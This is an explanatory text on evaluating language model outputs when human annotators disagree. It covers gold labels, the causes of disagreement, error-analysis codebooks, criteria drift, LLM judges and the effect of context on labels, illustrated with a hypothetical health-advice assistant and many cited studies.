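# Evaluating language model outputs when people disagree about the right answer

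## What evaluation assumes and where disagreement comes from

Evaluating a language model means collecting its outputs and judging how good they are. When a question has a known answer, as in arithmetic, evaluators can compare the output with that answer. But many properties people care about, such as whether a reply is safe, helpful or faithful to its source, have no answer key. Evaluators have to ask people to judge these, and people who look carefully at the same reply often disagree.

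The makers of a health-advice assistant might want to know how often its replies to questions about symptoms and medicines are safe. To find out, someone has to label each reply "safe" or "unsafe". Real evaluations are similar. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians marked chatbot answers as "Acceptable" or "Problematic", with one physician per question because the team lacked capacity for more. This design avoids conflicting labels, but it cannot show whether a second physician would have chosen differently.

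### The standard procedure

Evaluators begin by collecting items to judge. Here, each item is a user's question together with the assistant's reply. Evaluators assume that the collection resembles what users will actually ask. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the choice of population and sample determines what a score means beyond the items themselves. If the questions are mostly about colds, for example, a good score is weak evidence of how well the assistant will handle questions about drug interactions.

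Next the evaluators write down what "safe" means, in a sentence or a rubric (a list of criteria). They assume that the word has one relevant meaning and that their text captures it. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to settle the definition before they build a way to measure it, partly so that more people can join the debate. Doctors and patients can debate whether leaving out a rare side effect makes a reply unsafe, even though few of them can debate a scoring script.

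Then several annotators, the people who assign labels, judge each item independently. This step relies on two assumptions that may not hold: that everything annotators need is on the screen, and that one competent annotator is as good as another. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that annotators usually receive very little context, even though context can change the labels they choose.

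The evaluators then merge the labels on each item into one gold label, which they treat as correct, usually by majority vote. This method assumes that each item has a single correct label and that anyone who chose a different one made a mistake.

Finally, a metric is a rule that turns the labels into a score for the assistant. The simplest metric is the share of replies with the gold label "safe". It treats all unsafe replies alike, so advice that could kill someone lowers the score no more than advice that is slightly out of date.

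When there are too many replies for people to read, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades outputs in place of a person. They usually check the judge by counting how often its labels match the gold labels. This check relies on every assumption made so far. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have more than one defensible rating, and therefore no true gold label to match. Counting matches penalizes a judge as much for agreeing with a reasonable minority as for misreading the reply.

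### Agreement can be perfect and the measurement wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) summarizes these, in terms borrowed from political science, as whether a measurement can be repeated and whether it is right. Random errors reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which push every label in the same direction, reduce validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to LLM judges.

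Suppose the makers of the health assistant try to end disagreements among their annotators by adopting the rule that a reply is safe if and only if it recommends seeing a doctor. One user describes chest pain spreading down the left arm, and the assistant suggests resting over the weekend and seeing a doctor on Monday. Another user has a paper cut, and the assistant suggests soap, water and a plaster. Following the rule, all five annotators label the first reply safe and the second unsafe, so they agree completely but are wrong both times. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, give a similar warning about labelling comments as derogatory whenever they contain a word from a fixed list. That rule always gives a definite answer, but how good the answer is depends on the list.

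The same failure has happened in health care with no annotators involved. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American models that select patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that the most expensive patients have the greatest need. Costs are easy to record consistently, but even precise records would understate the needs of patients with poor access to care, who run up smaller bills than equally sick patients with better access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

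Agreement among annotators is some evidence of reliability but very weak evidence of validity, because annotators can share a mistaken assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed people who design and run labelling projects. Several of them knew about this limitation but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect to see it.

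### Four sources of disagreement

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because it has at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some disagreement comes from annotator mistakes. Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about back pain, and the assistant replies, "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on warfarin, and ask your pharmacist what you can take instead." An annotator near the end of a long shift sees the two drug names together and marks the reply unsafe, but would change the label on a second look. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed tended to describe errors from tiredness and keyword-spotting more than deliberate cheating. Training, feedback and shorter sessions help reduce these errors.

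Majority voting also reduces errors. If three annotators each mislabel 5% of items, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) explains that majority voting deals with mistakes that are infrequent and independent. If all three annotators skim for drug names, however, they will tend to mislabel the same reply, and the majority label will be wrong.

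Annotators can disagree because an item is ambiguous. Suppose a user writes, "He's had one already, can I give him another?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, one more tablet tonight is fine." One annotator pictures a grown man with a headache and labels the reply safe. Another pictures a toddler and labels it unsafe. Each has judged correctly for the patient they imagined. Guerdan and colleagues call a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to single out one interpretation. Their example is "William is such a Cheesehead!", which an American may read as affection for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and a Dutch reader may read as a wartime slur.

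Training doesn't help an annotator work out who "he" is when the earlier messages are missing. The evaluator can supply those messages, add a "cannot tell" option, or state which reading to assume, such as the most dangerous plausible one. Some evidence links missing information to more disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied a large set of physicians' judgments of AI replies to health questions. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the information was complete. However, these categories accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

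People can disagree about an output because the criterion for judging it is vague. Suppose a user with hay fever asks what to take, and the assistant names a common antihistamine and warns of drowsiness but leaves out the rarer side effects. People who all understand the reply the same way and see what is missing can still disagree about how complete a reply has to be to count as safe. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task vague because it does not clearly indicate where to draw the line.

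Ambiguity and vagueness are easy to confuse, since both leave an item with more than one defensible label. An evaluator can tell them apart by asking what would settle the dispute. With the tablets, a fact about the patient would settle it. With the antihistamine, the annotators could know everything about the patient and the drug and still disagree, because they have no threshold for a safe reply. The evaluator has to write one, perhaps that a safe reply must mention any side effect that calls for emergency care.

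Detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement between annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had people label posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 72.5% in a group given a short definition and 93.7% in a group given full guidelines. The second group had learned to apply one standard, but their higher agreement does not show that the standard was valid.

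**Some disagreements reflect a real difference of values or knowledge.** Suppose a user says that work has left them hopeless and unable to sleep. The assistant responds warmly, suggests a therapist and explains how to get a referral, but does not mention that it is an AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists rate replies of this kind on how clearly they set out the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply made no claim to be therapy and pointed to professional help. Both used the same rubric and had practised together in a 90-minute session. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that more practice might have brought the scores closer, but their interviews suggest that the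 psychiatrists disagreed about what such a system owes its users. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common this kind of disagreement is, but it does show that it can persist among experts who share a rubric.

Differences in knowledge can look the same in the data as other sources of disagreement. Suppose a user on the contraceptive pill asks for something herbal for low mood, and the assistant suggests St John's wort. Two annotators consider it a harmless plant remedy. The third, a pharmacist, knows that it can stop the pill from working, but the majority label is still "safe". Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that an annotator far from the average is biased, because that annotator may simply know more. If the pharmacist shares this fact, the other two will probably change their labels. Knowledge that comes from living in a particular community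 is harder to teach in a training session, and convictions about the proper role of AI don't come from a lack of training.

When annotators disagree because their values differ, the evaluator has to choose between two options that Röttger and colleagues describe. One is to survey the range of beliefs and keep it visible in the data. The other is to pick one belief, write it down, and ask annotators to apply it whatever they personally think. Training helps with the second option, but only partly, because guidelines always have gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment. Training also gets annotators to follow a policy without necessarily convincing them that it is right.

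### Telling the sources apart

A two-to-one vote for "safe" looks the same whatever caused the disagreement. Other researchers classify these causes differently. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for gaps in the instructions and call a gap in the item "impossibility". Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. They stress that these interact, so the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* that a single reply can both be ambiguous and divide people over values.

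Some inexpensive checks can help show why annotators disagree. An annotator who sees the same reply a few weeks later and reverses the label probably made a mistake at least once. One who repeats the label may hold a settled view, or may have read an ambiguous text the same way both times, so the evaluator should also ask for a short reason. A "cannot tell" button catches many ambiguous items. These checks are not standard practice, and even large datasets often lack the necessary records. In the physicians' judgments that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82% of the variation in labels unexplained. No physician had judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell how much of that variation was inconsistency and how much was considered judgment about particular cases.

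Misjudging the cause of disagreement also harms annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error, and rejected and refused to pay large numbers of workers. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, the replacement workers will disagree just as much.

### When a contested label is good enough

An evaluation can still support a conclusion when labels are contested, as long as the conclusion is the same under every defensible way of assigning them. Suppose the makers of the health assistant compare two versions on 1,000 replies each. For the old version, 700 replies are safe by any reasonable standard and 100 are contested, so its true rate of safe replies is between 70% and 80%. For the new version, 840 are safe and 60 are contested, so its rate is between 84% and 90%. The new version is safer however the disputes are resolved. If 250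 of the old version's replies had been contested, its range would have been 70% to 95%, which overlaps the new version's range, and the counts alone would not have shown which version was safer.

Guerdan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a model that does the labelling. The usual score is the probability that the model's label matches the gold label. They propose using the probability that the model's label is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. In their simulation, the usual score was too low, and the shortfall grew with the share of items that had several correct labels. But under their proposal, a model that answered "safe" on every contested reply would get full marks on all of them, which the makers of a health assistant would not want. Someone also has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and that decision can be as contested as the labels.

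A contested label is also good enough when the evaluator claims no more than the label supports. Trained annotators can check whether an output is "unsafe under the clinic's written policy" or "unsafe in the opinion of four in ten of the pharmacists we asked". The evaluator claims too much if the published result shortens either of these to "unsafe".

For the health assistant, then, an evaluator has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

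1. What actually goes wrong in the replies, as a careful reader sees it before fixing any categories?
2. What should annotators know about the user and the conversation when they label a reply?
3. May they know what happened to the user afterwards?
4. How far do independent annotators agree, once chance agreement is taken into account?
5. How many annotators does each reply need, and what happens to the dissenting labels?
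6. Which metric fits the decision that the score is meant to inform?
7. Can an LLM judge stand in for the annotators, and what test would establish that?
8. Does the judge favour replies from its own model or from a close relative?
9. If the judge makes mistakes at a known rate, how should the score change?
10. Does the score still track safety once developers compete to raise it?
11. Which conclusions hold even though some of the labels remain in dispute?

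## Reading outputs by hand and sorting the errors

To find out what goes wrong in an assistant's replies, someone has to read them. In error analysis, the reader writes a note on each fault and then sorts the notes into categories. The method comes from the social sciences, where researchers use it on interviews and survey answers. They build their categories from the material instead of starting with a ready-made list.

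### From notes to a codebook

The evaluator draws a sample of outputs, reads each one with the conversation around it, and writes a short note on anything that seems wrong. Researchers call this open coding. A "code" is a descriptive label, and the coding is "open" because the evaluator isn't limited to a preset list of labels. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend that an expert in the subject do this. They advise beginners to note only the first fault in each output, since an early mistake often causes the later ones.

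The next step is axial coding, in which the evaluator groups similar notes into categories and counts the outputs in each. The evaluator then writes a codebook so that someone else can sort the outputs the same way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave each category a name, a description, rules for when it applies and when it does not, and examples. It also included an "other" category for faults that the existing categories did not cover. Borderline examples are especially useful because coders rarely need help with obvious cases.

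A second person then applies the codebook without seeing the first person's labels. The two discuss where they differed, revise the codebook and relabel the outputs. They stop when new outputs add no new categories, a point known as saturation.

Suppose the makers of the health-advice assistant pick 100 of last month's replies at random and ask a pharmacist to read them. The pharmacist finds fault with 22 and writes notes like these:

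- Crushing chest pain. Four paragraphs on heartburn, then "call an ambulance" in the last line.
- Fever, stiff neck, rash. Says rest and fluids, nothing about urgent care.
- She said two messages earlier that she's pregnant. Suggests ibuprofen.
- Gives a dose of children's paracetamol without asking age or weight.
- Says antibiotics will clear up a cold.
- One mosquito bite, no other symptoms. Tells him to book a doctor's appointment.

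The pharmacist sorts the 22 notes into five categories and writes the codebook. A nurse then labels the same 100 replies blind. They agree about most of them, but the nurse finds no fault with three of the seven replies that the pharmacist put under "urgent warning missing or buried". All three tell the user to get help, but only at the very end. The nurse thinks that is enough, while the pharmacist thinks a frightened person may stop reading before the last line.

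They split the category, and "urgent warning buried" now applies when the advice to seek urgent care comes after other suggestions. The positive example is the chest-pain reply, and the negative example is a reply that opens with "call an ambulance now" and then discusses heartburn. The borderline example is a reply with one sentence of sympathy before the warning, which they decide does not count. When they relabel all 100 replies, they find a fourth buried warning in a reply that both had passed.

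| Category | First count | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning missing or buried | 7 | – |
| Urgent warning missing | – | 4 |
| Urgent warning buried | – | 4 |
| Advice conflicts with something the user said | 5 | 5 |
| No question about a fact the advice depends on | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong drug information | 3 | 3 |
| Needless referral to a doctor | 3 | 3 |
| Replies with a fault | 22 | 23 |

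The pharmacist and the nurse may still disagree about whether a buried warning makes a reply unsafe, but they can now agree on which replies have one. Separating buried warnings from missing ones also helps the engineers. They can fix a buried warning by moving it earlier in the reply, but a missing warning may mean that the assistant did not recognise the symptoms.

### What a second coder reveals

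Without a codebook, two careful people can produce lists of error labels that are hard to compare. For *TeXFix-Bench*, Venkateshmurthy (2026) and a second coder each labelled the same 168 faults in documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One used 22 labels and the other used 120, many of which fitted only one fault. Even after Venkateshmurthy mapped both lists onto 18 categories, the coders agreed on only 41% of the faults. Their kappa was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

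Some categories are hard to apply even with a codebook. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answer. They gave each of 14 models 2,310 scripted challenges, such as telling the model that its answer was completely false, and collected 32,340 replies. They took their categories from Conversation Analysis, a theory of how people conduct talk, rather than from open coding. One code, Claim Outcome, records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

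Two experts applied this code to 100 replies and agreed on 69 of them, for a kappa of 0.54. An LLM judge labelled all the replies, and its kappa with one of the experts was 0.52 on a sample of 320. Much of the disagreement was about how far a claim had changed. In one example, a model first writes that the Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989. When challenged, it replies that the wall didn't exactly fall but was opened on that date. Alnasser and colleagues label this "modified", though a reader could defend "maintained". When they merged those two categories, and merged "abandoned" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67. The finding that models kept at least part of their claim in 83% of replies is therefore better supported than the finding that they modified it in 18%.

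The similar kappas also didn't show how often the judge differed from the experts. When both experts chose the same one of the four labels, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% with the merged categories.

Merging categories nearly always makes agreement easier, but it can erase a distinction the evaluator wanted to measure. Alnasser and colleagues coded apologies separately from changes of claim, and found that 58.7% of the replies with an apology still maintained the original claim. A single "backed down" label would have obscured this. Higher agreement after a revision also doesn't prove that the codebook has improved. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the wording of rubrics without consulting human labels. LLM judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

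### Which outputs to read, and how many

A random sample of outputs shows how common an error is. If 4 of 100 randomly chosen replies are missing a warning, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 10%. But the pharmacist spends most of the time reading replies with nothing wrong.

Reading only failures, such as replies that users complained about, turns up more kinds of error per hour. But the evaluator cannot use them to estimate error rates without knowing how many faulty replies drew no complaint. Users notice a needless referral but seldom notice false information about a drug, because they did not know the answer when they asked. The taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes entirely from conversations between AI agents that ended in a wrong answer, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss problems in conversations that ended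 in a right answer.

Some faults are easy to miss because the output appears to work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security holes in code that AI agents had written or repaired and that had passed its functional checks. They confirmed 170 such cases in 1,030 runs. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these cases. They chose later batches of tasks to fill gaps in their categories, so this percentage does not estimate how often agents make this mistake elsewhere.

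An evaluator can use both samples, searching the complaints for new kinds of error and then counting how often those errors occur in the random replies.

Suppose none of the 100 random replies recommends a dangerous dose. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. So the makers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. For an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a day, that allows up to 1,500 dangerous recommendations a day. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs read, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no cases. The calculation assumes that the pharmacist would recognise every dangerous dose.

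Saturation is a sensible point to stop reading, but the same arithmetic means that it does not show that the list of codes is complete. Bai and colleagues stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 runs produced no new code. Even if those 100 runs had been random, unseen kinds of failure could together have affected up to about 3% of runs. Two of their ten final codes rest on a single case each, which suggests that other rare kinds remain. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends reading at least 100 varied records of user sessions, and more for as long as the reader is still learning something.

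### Criteria drift

The pharmacist and the nurse changed their standard partway through, and this seems to be normal. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine developers using a tool for grading model outputs. The supplied task was to extract named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Two developers first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another had to rethink the rule on hashtags after finding that some outputs gave "#Nike" and others just "Nike". Several wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output.

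Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are by grading. One developer who had chosen criteria before grading said afterwards, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." The study was small, and its participants had little time to repeat the process, so it cannot show whether their criteria would eventually have stopped changing. Shankar and colleagues doubted they would have, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

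A rubric written before anyone has read the outputs is therefore suspect. The makers of the health assistant might well have started with the criterion "advises urgent care when the symptoms call for it", and all four replies with buried warnings would have passed.

Newer tools try to build rubrics from outputs. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two rubrics for grading spreadsheets made by AI agents. The rubric that a model wrote from the task and the starting spreadsheet passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs, while the rubric that the paper's system developed with the help of an attempted solution passed 29.5%. The system was also given the differences between the reference solution and the starting spreadsheet, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of reading attempts. In *Rubricon* (2026), refining a rubric for a medical emergency against actual responses raised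 its correlation with a physician's rubric from 0.61 to 0.93. In a second example, the correlation rose only from 0.63 to 0.68. The paper presents both examples as illustrations, not averages.

There is also a reasonable case for writing criteria without seeing any responses. Annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) did this to prevent "post-hoc bias". The developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have understood the task better, or they may only have got used to what the model produced. Hasanbeig and colleagues saw both effects when they revised rubrics against attempts from three families of models. AI reviewers judged that 11 of 19 revisions improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. Some of those 4 made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

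The reason for changing a criterion matters. "Put the urgent warning first" is a good rule for any health assistant, because people stop reading. But if the makers dropped the rule about asking a child's weight because their assistant seldom asks, the score would rise without making any child safer. One compromise is to write the rubric while reading one set of outputs, record a reason for every change, and then freeze the rubric and score a fresh set.

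People's judgments can change even when the rubric stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers corrected each person's later scores by how much that person's rating of a control idea had changed. The pharmacist could likewise relabel a few old replies each month. Experience alone may not improve accuracy much. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that over two rounds, people evaluating chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

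### Objections to the method

A hundred outputs is a small sample, but it is enough to find common errors. An error that affects 5% of replies has a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 1% has only a 63% chance. The counts are also too rough to show small differences. If four of this month's 100 replies are missing a warning and seven of next month's are, the assistant may not have changed.

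Categories built for one product are also hard to compare with those built for another. Shared lists help, and translation has well-established ones. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues derived 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents from 150 records and released more than 1,600 labelled records. But when *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied that list to three failures of its own, one did not fit cleanly under any entry. A team that adopts a shared list still needs an "other" category and someone to read the errors placed in it.

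The objection that categories reflect the views of whoever made them is harder to answer. Husain and Shankar acknowledge this and prefer a single expert with the final say, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". That gives consistent labels, but a pharmacist may never note that an accurate reply is frightening. A second coder helps less if the two have trained together. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five language models apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI assistant. An expert then compared their work without knowing who had chosen which codes. For the code "entire lesson planning", the human coders agreed fairly well by the study's standards. But when only one side had applied a code, the expert endorsed 32% of the human uses and 56% of the models' uses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people had shared too narrow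 a reading. For the health assistant, a patient might be a more useful second coder than another pharmacist.

### Language models as coders

Liu and colleagues also give some of the best evidence on whether models can do the coding. Two human coders' sets of codes for a message had an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.30 for a human and a model. Yet when the expert compared a human's codes with a model's and preferred one, the expert chose the human's only 51.5% of the time. The results varied widely between codes. For "tiered scaffolding", which requires the coder to infer that a teacher is planning for pupils at different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. All these preferences came from one expert, and many of the figures for single codes are based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

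Inventing the categories is a different task from applying them. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human coders each develop codes for 903 survey answers. They measured how similarly the two grouped the answers, with 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for the broader themes, but for codes it ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 depending on the survey question. Only one person coded each question, so the study doesn't show whether two people would have agreed any better.

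A model can also produce a tidy grouping that loses the important detail. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag", which a model files under "performance issues", so the makers miss a specific problem they could fix. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote the first labels for 1,000 errors, producing 415 codes. People reviewed every change it proposed and did the final grouping themselves.

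Husain and Shankar suggest that a person annotate at least 30 records before seeing any suggestions from a model, because early suggestions can bias what the person notices. After that, the model can search the remaining records for similar faults, and the person accepts or rejects each one.

Models can also check finished labels. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to compare automatic labels of an AI agent's activities with the codebook. This revealed a systematic error: the labels often recorded general reading when the agent was inspecting code to test a specific hypothesis. Checking can also improve human labels. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), examining a model's apparent mistakes across a large collection led the researchers to tighten their own coding rules and correct some of the gold labels.

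## Labels that depend on context

Even with a good codebook, annotators can label the same text differently because they know different things about where it came from. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise on its own, but someone posted it on a Wikipedia discussion page in reply to a comment that included the words "you're inherently stupid", so it was probably sarcastic.

Evaluators must decide how much of the conversation to show annotators, and whether to tell them who is speaking and in what setting. Evaluators must also decide whose interpretation counts, because the writer, the person addressed and an outside observer may understand the words differently. If the instructions leave these points open, each annotator will decide them on their own.

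### How much of the conversation to show

Much of the evidence on how context affects labels comes from research on toxic comments, meaning those rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged each comment. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and the other four non-toxic.

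Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used a much larger sample and found that when context changed how toxic a post seemed, it usually made the post seem milder. They took 10,000 online posts, each already labelled by ten annotators without context, and asked five new annotators to label each post after seeing the one before it. The share of annotators who found the post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. One example is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile until the reader learns that the previous post asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. When they reduced the shares to a toxic or non-toxic label, 94.7% of posts kept the same label.

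Both studies used different annotators with and without context, and neither included a second group without context to measure how often labels change just because the annotators do. The shares in the larger study are also hard to compare because a post that one annotator in ten finds toxic has a share of 10%, while a group of five can only produce multiples of 20%.

A third dataset reduces this problem because the same pool of annotators labelled tweets alone and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, report that 12% of the labels changed, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. One of the three researchers read all 1,070 changed tweets and judged that 55% needed the context, that the annotators had mislabelled 31% in one of the two rounds, and that the remaining 14% were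 unclear. By this one person's judgement, context properly changed about 6.6% of all the labels.

The direction of the effect seems to depend on the source. Many of the tweets relabeled non-toxic contained swearing used only for emphasis, whereas Wikipedia editors may be more likely to phrase insults politely. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction from one dataset to another.

Showing more of the conversation doesn't always help. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers went back to showing a single previous comment and asked workers whether it was more or less toxic than the one they were labelling, a question they could not answer without reading the previous comment.

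### Why a rare effect can matter

The 5% change is small because most comments are harmless whatever came before them, but anyone testing a toxicity filter cares mostly about the comments that some readers consider toxic. In the Wikipedia study, the group without context labelled 11 comments toxic and the group with context labelled 16. Only seven comments were on both lists, so the groups disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them considered toxic.

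Averages can hide the benefit of context in the same way. Xenos and colleagues gave an existing toxicity detector the previous post as well as the one it was scoring. This visibly reduced its error on posts whose toxicity share changed by at least 0.2 with context, but made no visible difference across the whole sample.

Suppose the makers of the health assistant show annotators the earlier messages in each conversation, and 20 of 1,000 labels (2%) change. If the sample includes 40 pregnant users and all 20 changes are in their conversations, half of the original labels for pregnant users were wrong. The makers should report results for these users separately and look for more of their conversations, because a random sample contains so few.

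Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts would change label with context, and used it to pick 250 posts from a collection of two million. These included clearly more context-sensitive posts than 250 chosen at random. An evaluator could use a similar model to decide which items need the extra time to read in context, as long as they also check a random sample for cases the model misses.

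### Who is speaking, and to whom

Some labels depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. For example, a reclaimed slur may be friendly when a member of the group says it but an insult when an outsider does. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, met this problem when they labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Their annotators were not supposed to guess who the speaker was, so they typically marked reclaimed words "Cannot say". Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the labels for some dialects. Telling annotators about the speaker would have avoided the problem, but they might then have relied on stereotypes.

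They also kept "Cannot say" separate from "No consensus". In the end, annotators gave the first label to 40 clips that they agreed did not contain enough information, and the second to 8 clips that they still disagreed about after discussion. More context might settle the 40, but not necessarily the 8.

Privacy depends even more on the people involved. When an AI agent reschedules a meeting, it may be fine to mention the user's hospital appointment to the user's sister but not to a client. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 human judgments of messages that AI agents had written for users in invented scenarios. Annotators marked whether each of two possible messages leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed.

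The annotators read a short story about the people involved and the user's instruction, but they did not see the emails, calendars and stored memories that the agent had searched. They mostly had to spot omissions by noticing that one message contained something useful that the other lacked, so they would have had trouble spotting a fact missing from both. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions, although Tamber and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how rarely annotators marked an omission.

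LLM judges also disagreed about these messages. Tamber and colleagues had four judges label new messages, with and without seeing how people had judged two other messages for the same scenario. Seeing the human judgments raised the average kappa between judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks, and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Judges that read the same notes may agree more even if the notes are wrong, so comparing the judges with careful human labels is more informative. The researchers labelled 60 messages themselves. When a judge saw human judgments of the other message in the pair, its average kappa with the researchers' leak labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The notes therefore seem to have improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than the agreement between judges would suggest.

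### Whose standpoint counts

Even when everyone has the same context, the writer and the reader may disagree about what a text means. Sarcasm is a good test because the writer knows whether it was intended. For *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), Twitter users submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and explained why the first was sarcastic. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the author had berated them in front of the audience.

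Three outside annotators then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority label counted. They missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they considered sarcastic, 50 (45%) were not meant that way. Oprea and Magdy conclude that outside labels for sarcasm should not be trusted. That is right if the aim is to recover what writers meant, but a company that wants to know whether its chatbot's replies will come across as sarcastic needs to measure readers' impressions.

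The outside annotators also knew nothing about the book signing, so the study can't separate the effect of standpoint from the effect of missing context. For *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), Jang and Frassinelli collected labels from both writers and outsiders, all of whom knew the context. People wrote replies to imagined situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants, and then rated how sarcastic their own replies were. Four or six other people read the situations and rated each writer's replies. The writers considered 31% of the 7,040 replies sarcastic and the outsiders 34%, but these totals don't show how often the two groups picked the same replies. Models trained and tested on the outsiders' labels consistently did better than models trained and tested on the writers' labels, so a higher score may only mean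 that the evaluator chose the standpoint that is easier to predict.

Because a chatbot's reply has no human author to ask, the evaluator usually has to choose between the judgment of the user and that of an outside expert. The user knows what the question meant and whether the answer helped, but the expert is better at spotting a dangerous mistake. For example, a user may be pleased with a reply that a pharmacist would call unsafe. When an agent discloses personal information, the person it concerns may be neither the user nor the recipient, and may object even when both of them are happy.

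### Prompts that leave things out

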